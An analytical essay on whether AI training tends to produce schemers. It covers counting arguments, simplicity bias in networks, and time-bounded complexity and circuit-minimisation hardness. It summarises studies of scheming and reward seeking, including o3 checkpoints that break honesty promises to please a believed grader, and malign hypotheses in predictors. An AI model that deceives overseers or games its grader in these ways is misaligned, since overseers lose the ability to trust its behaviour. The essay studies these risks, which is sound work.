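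They count the possible functions for a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. Fixing the answers to the 992 training problems removes only about 4,267 of those digits. Of the functions that remain, only about one in 10 to the power of 185 million gets at least half of the other sums right. Yet networks trained on this problem do learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

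Networks can represent functions that fit their training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on held-out data, which produced networks that fitted the training set almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the held-out set. In one of their experiments, ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data, though it passed close to many solutions that scored below 53 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

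Belrose and Pope trace the problem to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, if every angle at which a falling die could come to rest were equally likely, the die would often end up balanced on a corner.

The parody works against anyone who counts functions and treats them as equally likely, but it is weaker evidence about how common schemers are. We know that networks overfit less than the count predicts because we can test them on held-out data. A schemer would pass the same tests, since it does well on purpose. Deep learning's success on new data is therefore little evidence of why a model does well.

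Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he puts more trust in a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. It holds that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight without a further account of training. He concedes that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that there also seem to be lots of ways to overfit, and that many researchers once drew the same kind of conclusion about overfitting and were wrong. Their reply seems right, but Carlsmith concludes only that one shouldn't dismiss scheming in advance, and it would have been reasonable not to dismiss overfitting before anyone had trained a large network.

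### Counting algorithms instead of functions

Another reply also uses a counting argument, but it counts programs. Suppose every program is exactly 20,000 bits long, and a program that adds numbers needs only the first 300. The machine ignores the remaining 19,700 bits, so 2¹⁹⁷⁰⁰ of the programs add. A program that memorises the 992 training sums has to store about 14.3 bits for each, or some 14,200 bits. Even if the rest of that program took no space, only 2⁵⁸⁰⁰ programs would begin with that table. Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that begin with any one such table by a factor of about 2¹³⁹⁰⁰, so the parody fails.

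Programs that give wrong answers outside the training set outnumber the ones that memorise in this crude way. Each is rarer than plain addition. For example, the program "add, but answer 0 if the first number is 7,391" takes perhaps a hundred extra bits, which makes it rarer by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰. It fits the training data if 7,391 never comes up there, and it errs on only one pair in 10,000.

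Counting algorithms in this way amounts to using the universal prior, because each extra bit in a program halves the number of ways to complete it. So the repaired counting argument for scheming is an argument about program length. It differs slightly from Hubinger's argument because it counts all the schemers, not only the simplest.

If every concept in the earlier model with 2⁵⁰ concepts has a 50-bit label, no goal is simpler than any other. If half the concepts would motivate scheming, the schemers have a combined weight of 2⁴⁹ × 2⁻⁵⁰ = 1/2, while a single honest goal has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰. The schemers outweigh that goal by a factor of 2⁴⁹ without any advantage in simplicity. But if training has made the intended goal so prominent that its label takes only 3 bits, that goal has a weight of 1/8, and all the others together have at most 7/8. The result depends almost entirely on the length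 of one concept's label, about which there is hardly any evidence.

Carlsmith warns against conflating these two arguments. If schemers are called "simple" because they have a large share of the prior probability, he calls this trivial simplicity, since it restates the probability without giving a reason for it. Belrose and Pope similarly argue that an efficient language gives likely hypotheses short descriptions by design, so we can't use intuitions about simplicity to learn what is likely.

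### Whether networks favour simple functions

All versions of the argument need training to favour simple models in some sense that isn't trivial. One theoretical reason to expect this comes from Levin's result about the universal prior. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with randomly chosen parameters computes the function f. Then

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c depends on the architecture and on how one draws the parameters, but not on f.

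The proof encodes each function f in about −log₂ P(f) bits, so more probable functions get shorter codewords. A function with a probability of one in a thousand gets a codeword of about 10 bits. A program that contains a description of the network and of the random draw can compute the probability of every function and construct the code from these probabilities. The codeword and the program together describe f, so K(f) is at most −log₂ P(f) + c. Rearranging this gives the bound.

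Carlsmith suspects that the result is close to empty because it applies to any distribution over parameters, though he says he hasn't looked into it in depth. A small case supports him. There are 128 inputs of seven bits, so a function that answers each with a 0 or a 1 is a table of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. If they were all equally likely, the bound would be only that K(f) is at most 128 + c. Every table of 128 bits satisfies this, because a program can contain the table. So the bound holds even when there is no preference for simplicity. The constant c also has to cover a description of the network, which could easily take more than 128 bits.

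The bound also works in one direction only. A complex function can't be likely, but a simple function may be very unlikely.

Measurements are more informative than the bound. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis took a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. They drew its parameters at random ten billion times and recorded which of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions it computed each time. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and almost certainly none would come up twice. Some came up many times, and those had regular tables. A function that appears ten times in ten billion draws has an estimated probability of one in a billion, about 10²⁹ times what it would be if all functions were equally likely. Carlsmith also finds such results more substantive than the bound.

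Chris Mingard and colleagues proposed a link between untrained and trained networks in 2020: training behaves roughly like drawing random parameters until the network fits the data. Suppose the training data give the answers for 64 of the 128 inputs. Then 2⁶⁴ functions fit the data, and if they were all equally likely, the chance that training would find the intended one would be about one in 18 quintillion. If instead random parameters produce the intended function with a probability of one in a million, and all the other functions that fit have a combined probability of one in a million, the chance is one half.

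Mingard and colleagues tested this picture in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They again used functions of binary inputs, and they varied the preference for simplicity by changing the spread of the initial weights. Similar inputs give similar outputs when the spread is small, but a large spread makes small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The network then behaves chaotically, and its preference for simple functions weakens. They accurately predicted what trained networks learned by multiplying each function's probability under random parameters by how well it fits the data. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong preference did well on new inputs and the chaotic ones did worse.

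A mild preference for simple functions isn't enough to make a network likely to learn one, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Unless the probability of each function falls by about half per bit, the complex functions are together more likely than the simple ones. Ordinary networks had a preference strong enough to offset the growing number of functions.

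This is good evidence that some networks are biased towards simple functions, and that the bias helps them. The bias changes with the initial weights, so it depends on how a network is set up and has to be measured again for each new setup. The evidence also comes from tables of 128 bits, which are far smaller than a language model, so the result may not extend to one.

### Short programs that look like noise

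Since K is uncomputable, both groups estimated complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which common file formats such as ZIP also use. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it differs from everything seen so far. A repetitive string yields fewer, longer pieces than a random string of the same length, such as a record of coin flips. The compressed string and a program to unpack it together describe the original, so their combined length is an upper bound on K.

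A short program can produce a string in which Lempel-Ziv compression finds no repetition. For example, a function could read 20 input bits as a number k and output the k-th binary digit of π. The table of its outputs has 1,048,576 bits. A program of perhaps a few thousand bits prints the whole table, but Lempel-Ziv compression would leave it at around a million bits.

If a function that networks often compute has a short compressed table, the table certifies that K is small and so that the function is simple. For functions that networks rarely compute, a high Lempel-Ziv estimate doesn't show that K is high. For example, a function that outputs the digits of π has low complexity, but a random network will almost certainly never compute it. The experiments therefore support a preference for functions with regularities that Lempel-Ziv compression can detect, which are only some of the simple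 functions.

Hubinger's argument needs more than that. "Maximise hydrogen" may be a short goal, but the full table of a hydrogen-maximising model's outputs results from a great deal of planning, and there is no obvious reason it should compress better than an honest model's table. The measurements so far concern a preference for regular tables, which is different from a preference for short goals.

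Belrose and Pope think the evidence on this point favours honesty. Networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, and a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when a subtle cue indicates that it could get away with scheming. This is a fair point against schemers that wait for a single signal, but it is hard to know how strong it is, because honest language models also react sharply to small changes, such as adding the word "not" to an instruction.

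Carlsmith also questions whether a preference for simple functions would extend to goals. The preference may help networks because patterns in the real world tend to be simple, but goals have no such pattern to match. If it did extend to goals, it would resemble the habit of a person who prefers simple moral principles despite believing that there are no moral facts.

### What reinforcement learning selected in recent experiments

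Researchers can also study which motives training produces, without measuring complexity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines models that aim for whatever the grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. Such a model behaves exactly like an honest one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

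The experiment used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning (training by reward), in a run without safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy trained on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described the grader as preferring one style of code and the users or OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The other copy trained on documents with these preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style its own documents said the grader preferred, the model is sensitive to what it thinks earns reward. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader's preference rose during reinforcement learning. Little changed when the documents instead described two other authorities with opposite preferences.

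In another test, the model promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Their explanation is that following the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many different training environments, so more training makes a model more likely to find it and rely on it. Simplicity plays no part in this account. The results also do not show that o3 was a schemer. The measure picks up both models that want reward for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, and only the second kind could be schemers.

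The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to help researchers measure the training pressures behind these changes, so that they can compare and test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. Researchers might use such measurements to test the argument that training favours simple goals.

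A related study, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates a trait's spread to its correlation with success. Suppose half of a model's answers show some trait and receive an average reward of 0.6, while the others average 0.4. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the trait's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, even if the trait did not cause the higher reward. In the study's toy experiment, a trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it was positively correlated with good answers and less common when the correlation was negative. If no answer showed the trait at the start, it could not spread.

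A preference for simplicity could still affect that last condition, because it may determine how common a motive is before selection starts. In *Physics of RL*, a toy model of when reward-seeking emerges, enough variety in the training tasks made reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, however rare it was at first. This suggests that the starting point need not be decisive. For example, a motive that starts 20 bits behind has odds of about one in a million, but if each round of training doubles those odds, they become even after 20 rounds.

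Some current arguments still appeal to simplicity. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists the simplicity of wanting reward as one reason to expect reward seekers. But it adds that there is no special reason to expect reward seekers over other models that aim at whatever gets them selected, such as models that care only about the payoff from a single action. The goals of these models are all about equally short, so simplicity does little to predict which one training will produce.

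## Time limits make the shortest program computable but hard to find or rule out

A trained network does a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and an answer that took a billion years would have no practical use. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and no program can compute it because some candidate programs never finish. Setting a time limit for every program makes the measure account for running time and makes it computable.

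The time-bounded complexity of a string x, written Kᵗ(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. A search can compute it by running programs from shortest to longest, for up to t steps each, until one prints x. Programs that would run forever don't block the search, because it stops them after t steps.

The search always ends, but it is very slow. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits, so running each one as a program for a million steps takes about 2.5 × 10³⁶ steps. A computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 80 billion years, and each extra bit of length doubles the time.

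Chaitin's theorem, which stops a sound formal theory from proving that K(x) is above a fixed constant, doesn't apply to Kᵗ(x). If no program of up to 100 bits prints x within a million steps, the record of an exhaustive search is a certificate of that, and any theory in which a computation can be checked step by step can prove it. But this is weaker than a lower bound on K(x), because a 60-bit program might print x one step after the limit. As t grows, Kᵗ(x) eventually falls to K(x) and stays there, but there is no general way to tell when this has happened.

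Levin proposed a measure that needs no fixed deadline. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, define it as

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ t), over all programs p that print x within t steps.

Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to Levin's measure as one extra bit of program. Suppose a 30-bit program prints x after 2⁵⁰ steps and a 60-bit program prints it after 2¹⁰ steps. The shorter program scores 80, and the longer one scores 70. Trying every program with a score of up to 70 takes about 2⁷⁰ steps for each possible program length, or roughly 10²³ steps in all.

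### Asking whether a small description exists

The minimum time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity problem (MINKT) is to decide whether some program of at most s bits prints a given string x within t steps. It is one of the central problems in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), a survey of how the difficulty of compression relates to the difficulty of learning.

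A network's full table of answers may be too long to print within any reasonable time limit, so it can make more sense to look for a small Boolean circuit that computes the answer to any single input. A Boolean circuit combines input bits through AND, OR and NOT gates into an output bit, and its size here is the number of AND and OR gates. The minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is the problem of deciding, given a function's complete truth table and a number s, whether a circuit of size at most s computes that function.

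A function of eight bits has a table with 256 rows. Copying the last bit needs no gates, and checking whether all eight bits are 1 needs seven. Almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible tables need more than 20 gates, by the same kind of counting that shows that most strings are incompressible.

Partial MCSP allows blanks in the table, and the circuit only has to match the filled-in rows. Training data gives a table like this. In the earlier example of 40 training inputs out of 256, the table has 216 blanks, and the question is how small a circuit can fit the 40 answers.

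A "yes" to any of these questions has a short certificate, namely the program or circuit itself. Checking it takes t steps for a program, or one pass through the table for a circuit. For "no", nobody knows a general certificate much shorter than a record of the whole search. Problems with quickly checkable certificates for "yes" make up the class NP. (MINKT counts t as part of the size of the question, so t steps is quick.)

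Knowing that a small circuit exists also doesn't provide the circuit itself. Ilango, in *Connecting Perebor Conjectures*, points out that researchers haven't ruled out an extreme case in which computing the size of the smallest circuit takes linear time but finding that circuit takes exponential time. Most researchers expect both tasks to need something like brute force.

### Whether these problems are NP-complete

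A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is by reduction, which means giving a fast translation of another NP-hard problem into it.

In *Constant Depth Formula and Partial Function Versions of MCSP are Hard*, Ilango repeats a story that Levin delayed publishing his theory of NP-completeness because he hoped to include MCSP. Whether MCSP is NP-complete is still open. In June 2026, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets called it a major open problem in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*. *OpenAI Math Collection*, an October 2026 list of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, has 40 headings in theoretical computer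 science, and none mentions MCSP. Nobody has shown that MINKT is NP-complete either.

Kabanets and Cai (2000), in *Circuit minimization problem*, identified an obstacle to reducing satisfiability to circuit minimization. The reduction must turn every unsatisfiable formula into a truth table that has no small circuit. Nearly every table qualifies, but the reduction must write down a particular one, and nobody knows how to construct tables that provably need large circuits. According to Loff, Sherif and colleagues (2026), in *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove*, the best lower bounds for explicit functions of n bits have not passed about 5n gates. For 20 bits that is 100 gates, whereas most functions of 20 bits need around 50,000.

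Researchers have had more success proving hardness for problems related to MCSP. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that partial MCSP and learning programs are both NP-hard, according to *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026). The learning result means that, given examples of a function, it is hard to tell whether a program of a certain size computes it or only programs larger by a modest factor do. The reductions use randomness but need no unproved hypothesis.

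So unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised solution, no fast method can determine, for every set of examples, the size of the smallest circuit that fits them. This result is about as close as complexity theory comes to the question of the simplest explanation of training data. But it concerns the hardest sets of examples, and a particular training set may be much easier.

For complete tables, Ilango found a reduction that works when every circuit can look up entries in a shared, infinite table of coin flips (a random oracle). With probability one over the coin flips, an NP-hard covering problem reduces to MCSP, although the reduction needs some extra information for each input length. He described this as the strongest evidence yet that MCSP is NP-complete, but it doesn't prove this for ordinary circuits, which have no such table.

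In 2025 Hirahara and Ilango proved a result for ordinary circuits and an approximate version of MCSP, under several strong assumptions. These include the existence of a particular kind of cryptographic proof and of functions, in a fairly small class, that need circuits of nearly the maximum size. Nearly all known reductions can also translate solutions efficiently in both directions. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had shown that, under plausible cryptographic assumptions, no reduction of that type works for approximate MCSP. Goldberg and colleagues note that Hirahara and Ilango's reduction avoids this limitation.

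Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets themselves study a version called implicit MCSP. Its input is a circuit that generates labelled examples, covering every possible input of some function. One has to distinguish functions with a circuit of size s from functions that no circuit, even of a size subexponential in s, can predict noticeably better than guessing. They prove this NP-hard under two assumptions:

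- There is a secure way to scramble programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function.
- No system for proving logical formulas is close to the best possible for all of them.

The digit-reading network described earlier shows why an implicit version matters. Its table has about 10²³⁶ rows, too many to write down as an input to MCSP. But a circuit that takes an image and returns the image together with the network's answer is a valid input to implicit MCSP. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary networks are among the hard cases, because the reduction builds its hard cases with cryptography. The proof is also non-constructive, so Goldberg and colleagues know that a reduction exists but can't write out its code.

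Even when a Boolean formula has a smaller equivalent, that fact has no obvious short certificate, because the two formulas must agree on every input. *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008) proves that deciding whether a smaller equivalent exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that contains NP and that most complexity theorists believe is larger.

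Allender and Hirahara show that if one-way functions exist, estimating circuit size or time-bounded complexity to within a very large factor is NP-intermediate, meaning that no fast algorithm solves it but it isn't NP-complete.

### Random strings and one-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs, and most of modern cryptography depends on such functions. In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is hard to compute on average. Here t is a fixed polynomial in n, the length of x, and "hard on average" means that, for some polynomial p, every fast randomised algorithm gets Kᵗ(x) wrong on at least a 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings x.

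One half of the proof builds a function that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Someone who could reverse this function could find Kᵗ(x) by looking for a program of length 1 that prints x, then one of length 2, and so on until the reversal succeeded. So if Kᵗ is hard on average, this function is hard to reverse.

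The theorem is about exact values. Nearly every random string of n bits has a complexity close to n, so an algorithm that always outputs n is usually only a few bits off. However, the simplicity arguments about scheming sometimes depend on a difference of a few bits.

A time limit also breaks the symmetry of information. Without one, describing x and then y given x takes about as many bits as describing y and then x given y. For example, let x be a pair of 1,000-bit primes and y their product. Describing either one takes about 2,000 bits. Multiplication then gives y from x, and factoring gives x from y if time is unlimited. With a time limit, describing y first takes extra bits as hints for finding x, if factoring is as hard as it appears. A few hint bits can't be enough, since one could then try every possible hint and factor the number quickly.

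Goldberg and colleagues report that one-way functions exist if and only if this symmetry fails on average for a version of Levin's measure that gives programs access to shared random bits. They also prove some hardness results without any assumption, for variants in which programs can guess. Such proofs are easier with Levin's measure because it lets programs run for exponential time.

### What the refuted hypothesis supported

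Several other hardness results relied on the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". Under ETH, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

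The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic published another soon afterwards. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the running time is about

2^(n log log n / √log n),

up to a constant factor in the exponent. The saving is tiny at any realistic size. If that constant is 1, the exponent for 2¹⁰⁰ variables is still about two-thirds of n.

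The algorithm doesn't speed up the search through 100-bit programs either. The obvious translation into 3-SAT needs variables for each of the million steps as well as for the 100 bits of program, so the algorithm would be far slower than trying every program.

Ilango's 2020 work on partial MCSP assumed ETH, as did his 2021 result on formulas, which he presented in a 2022 talk, *The Minimum Formula Size Problem is (ETH) Hard*. So did Glinskih and Riazanov, in *Partial Minimum Branching Program Size Problem is ETH-hard*, and Cavalar and colleagues, whose paper appeared three months before the refutation. With N for the length of the input, the results were:

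| What one tries to minimise | Input | Time needed if ETH were true |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit | A truth table with blanks | About N^(log log N) |
| A formula, which is a circuit where each gate's output is used once | A complete truth table | More than any polynomial |
| A branching program, which is a flowchart that reads one bit at each step | A truth table with blanks | About N^(log log N) |
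| A monotone circuit, which has no NOT gates | A list of examples | About N^(log N) |

As Fortnow points out, the conclusions may still be true even though their premise is false. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It rules out solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any constant c below 1, such as 0.99, but allows 2^(n / log n). The paper shows that many lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

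Ilango's bound for partial MCSP doesn't survive in this way. Ilango translates a puzzle about a graph on an n × n grid into a partial table for a function of 3n bits. Any circuit for this table needs at least 3n − 1 gates to combine its inputs, and a circuit of exactly that size exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution. So the hard question is whether the smallest circuit has exactly 3n − 1 gates or at least one more.

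Under ETH, the puzzle takes at least about 2^(n log n) steps. The table has 2^(3n) rows, so a fast method for partial MCSP would solve the puzzle in 2^(constant × n) steps, contradicting ETH. The contradiction depends entirely on the log n factor in the exponent. Such a method would solve 3-SAT with m variables and clauses in about 2^(m / log m) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, which is consistent with the weaker hypothesis.

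Partial MCSP is still known to be NP-hard because Hirahara's proof doesn't use ETH. The 2021 result on formulas does assume ETH, which is now known to be false. This is a greater loss because Glinskih and Riazanov called that result the frontier for complete truth tables.

The result on monotone circuits should still hold in a slightly weaker form. Cavalar and colleagues turn a 3-SAT formula with n variables into an instance whose length N is about 2^√n. Under ETH, solving it takes 2^(cn) steps, which is N^(c log N). Under a randomised version of the weaker hypothesis, it takes more than 2^(n^0.99) steps, which is about N^((log N)^0.98) and still more than any polynomial in N.

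Ilango's 2020 paper also shows, without assuming ETH, that minimising formulas with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates is NP-hard when the input is a complete truth table. This hardness holds under randomised reductions that take slightly more than polynomial time.

### If P equalled NP

P is the class of problems with fast solutions, and nobody knows whether it equals NP. In the Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), Fortnow called this the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes the classes differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

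If P equaled NP, finding the shortest program within a time limit would be fast. A computer could check whether any 1-bit program prints x within t steps, then any 2-bit program, and so on until it found the shortest length that works. It could then check whether a program of that length starting with 0 works, and determine the remaining bits one at a time in the same way. The record of the checks that ruled out every shorter length would be a short certificate of minimality.

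If P equaled NP, the smallest circuit for a truth table could also be found quickly, with or without blanks in the table. So could the smallest formula equivalent to a given one, because every problem in the polynomial hierarchy would have a fast solution. These searches would be fast in practice only if the algorithm were usable, and Fortnow notes that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow ever to run.

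*Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) says that a fast method for solving NP problems could find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof. It then asks what people could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do with today's AI and other tools. Certifying that a program is the shortest within its time limit is a plausible answer, since an AI system's failure to find a shorter program doesn't prove that none exists.

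### A fast test for complexity would break cryptography

Suppose someone had a fast test for high time-bounded complexity. Given a million-bit string, the test either confirms that the string is complex or gives no answer. It never confirms a string that a program shorter than 500,000 bits can print within the time limit, and it confirms at least one in ten of all million-bit strings. The second requirement is modest because almost all million-bit strings are complex.

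A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast method can distinguish from coin flips. Take a generator that stretches 1,000 bits into a million. Each output has a short description, made up of the seed and the generator's code, which might total 6,000 bits. The test therefore never confirms an output. Suppose we run the test on 50 strings from an unknown source. If the strings came from coin flips, the chance that the test would confirm none of them would be about one in 200, so the test would reliably distinguish the generator from coin flips.

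So if secure generators exist, which they do if one-way functions exist, there is no such test. The argument also rules out a rough test, because even a rough test could distinguish 6,000 bits from 500,000.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich used this reasoning in the 1990s to explain why proofs that functions need large circuits had stalled. They noticed that the known proofs all supplied a property of truth tables with three features, which Loff and colleagues describe as follows:

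- Usefulness: the hard function has the property, and no function with a small circuit does.
- Largeness: a noticeable share of all functions have it.
- Constructiveness: a fast algorithm can check for it, given the truth table.

Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural. A property with these features is a test of the kind just described, so natural proofs can't show that a function needs large general circuits if sufficiently secure generators exist. A fast method for MCSP would immediately supply such a property, which Murray and Williams (2017), in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*, give as a reason to think no fast method exists. Such a method would be useful, though, because a fast way to separate structured objects from random ones is often enough to build a learning algorithm, as the survey by Goldberg and colleagues explains.

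Loff and colleagues prove a barrier without any cryptographic assumption for a weaker class of circuits, those with a fixed number of layers, d. Johan Håstad's switching lemma shows that such a circuit needs about 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) gates to decide whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd. The test behind that proof is itself a circuit with few layers. Loff and colleagues use the switching lemma to construct generators that fool every test of this type, which implies that no proof based on such a test can establish a bound above 2^(n^(7/(d−5))) for any function. For 20 layers, the limit is 2^(n^(7/15)).

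The natural proofs barrier applies to methods that work for a large share of all strings. It does not rule out a proof about one string that uses a property random strings lack. Proving that a trained model is minimal would require finding such a property.

### How long a proof would have to be

A proof might also be short but hard to find. The argument about fast tests doesn't cover this possibility, because a test has to find its own evidence.

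Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs must be, treats the question as one about logical formulas. To express the claim "no circuit with 1,000 gates computes this table", one can describe an arbitrary circuit of that size with true-or-false variables and write a formula stating that it gets at least one row wrong. If the claim is correct, the formula is true for every setting of the variables. For a table with 20 inputs, each gate takes about 20 bits to describe, so 1,000 gates have around 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ settings, far too many for a proof to treat each separately.

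Razborov, Jan Krajíček and other researchers conjecture that when the circuit size is large enough, even strong propositional proof systems have no short proofs of such formulas, meaning proofs of length polynomial in the length of the truth table. In 1997, Rudich proposed a stronger cryptographic assumption, under which generators fool even tests that receive hints, such as a proof that a string has high complexity. If such a generator stretches 1,000 bits into a million, no proof system has short proofs of high time-bounded complexity for more than a tiny share of million-bit strings.

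Partial MCSP is NP-hard, so if all of its "no" answers had short certificates, every formula without a solution would have a short proof of that fact, which a randomized algorithm could check. Most complexity theorists think this is impossible. The same argument doesn't work for MCSP or MINKT, because nobody has shown that they are NP-hard.

Changing the proof system can help with particular formulas. Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák conjectured in 1989 that no system is optimal, meaning that for every system, another has much shorter proofs of some formulas. The theorem on implicit MCSP uses a version of this conjecture as its second assumption. Similarly, in Chaitin's theorem, adding an axiom can raise a theory's ceiling, but the new theory has a ceiling too.

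The two limits are otherwise very different. The example theory used earlier can't prove that K(x) is at least 5,025 for any string x, even with a proof of unlimited length. But if no program shorter than 5,025 bits prints x within a million steps, the theory can prove that. The obvious proof follows a search of about 10¹⁵¹⁹ steps, which no one could carry out. The belief that a much shorter proof usually doesn't exist rests on conjectures. A proof that P = NP would refute those conjectures but would not affect Chaitin's theorem.

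## Predictors limited to fast programs, and smallest circuits

The malign prior argument depends on programs that simulate a universe for billions of years until agents evolve in it. A predictor that considers only fast programs would exclude these programs and, unlike the universal prior, would be computable. It would be safer only if no fast program could do the same harm.

### Induction over a finite set of programs

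A predictor can treat every string of N bits as a program, give all the programs equal starting weight, and run each for at most T steps. Each program reads an input, such as an image, and outputs a probability that the label is 1. When the true label arrives, the predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that label. Its next prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, analyses this method in *From SLT to AIT* (2025), with a limit on memory as well as time.

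Although all strings have the same length, short programs still get more weight because the bits a program ignores can be anything. The strings that begin with a given L-bit program have a total weight of 2^(−L).

The error bound takes three steps. Loss is again the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened.

1. The probability that the predictor gives to the whole sequence of labels is the weighted average of the probabilities that the programs give to it.
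2. If an L-bit program gives the sequence a probability q, it contributes 2^(−L) × q to that average, so the predictor's probability is at least that large.
3. Taking logarithms, the predictor's total loss is at most the program's total loss plus L bits.

The predictor's total loss therefore exceeds that of the best program in the set by at most that program's length, however many labels arrive. If a 1,000-bit program has a total loss of 5,000 bits over a million labels, the predictor's is at most 6,000 bits.

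No such guarantee covers programs outside the set. Suppose each input is the product of two large primes, and the label is the second-to-last binary digit of the smaller one. A short program can factor the input and get every label right, so the universal prior would soon predict well. If factoring takes more than T steps, the best program in the set may do no better than guessing, and then the predictor could lose about one bit per label forever. Bushnaq observes that fast programs predict much of the real world well, but doesn't know why.

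With a time limit, the choice of language also affects which programs are allowed. An interpreter adds running time as well as bits, so a program that just meets the limit on one machine may exceed it on another and be excluded.

A time limit makes the set of malign hypotheses finite, since there are only 2^N programs, and it removes those that need more than T steps. It doesn't remove fast programs with an agent written directly into them, such as a small planner with a short goal that predicts well in order to stay in use. Given a definition of "malign" that a machine could apply within the limits, one could compute the total weight of the malign programs exactly, and Chaitin's theorem would not prevent this. But with N = 1,000, this would require running about 10³⁰¹ programs.

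### Penalising slow programs instead of excluding them

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Jürgen Schmidhuber penalized slow computation without setting a fixed time limit. He postulated that all outputs that no program can compute within time t should have a total prior probability inversely proportional to t. His speed prior comes from a search that runs in phases. In phase i, every program of length l ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i − l) steps, and each phase has half the weight of the one before.

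Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, this gives a program a weight of 2^(−2 × length) divided by its running time. They propose a variant with a weight of 2^(−length) divided by the running time, which matches Levin's measure. The two programs used earlier to illustrate that measure compare as follows:

| Prior | 30-bit program that takes 2⁵⁰ steps | 60-bit program that takes 2¹⁰ steps |
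|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰ |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2⁻¹¹⁰ | 2⁻¹³⁰ |
| Variant by Filan and colleagues | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 2⁻⁷⁰ |

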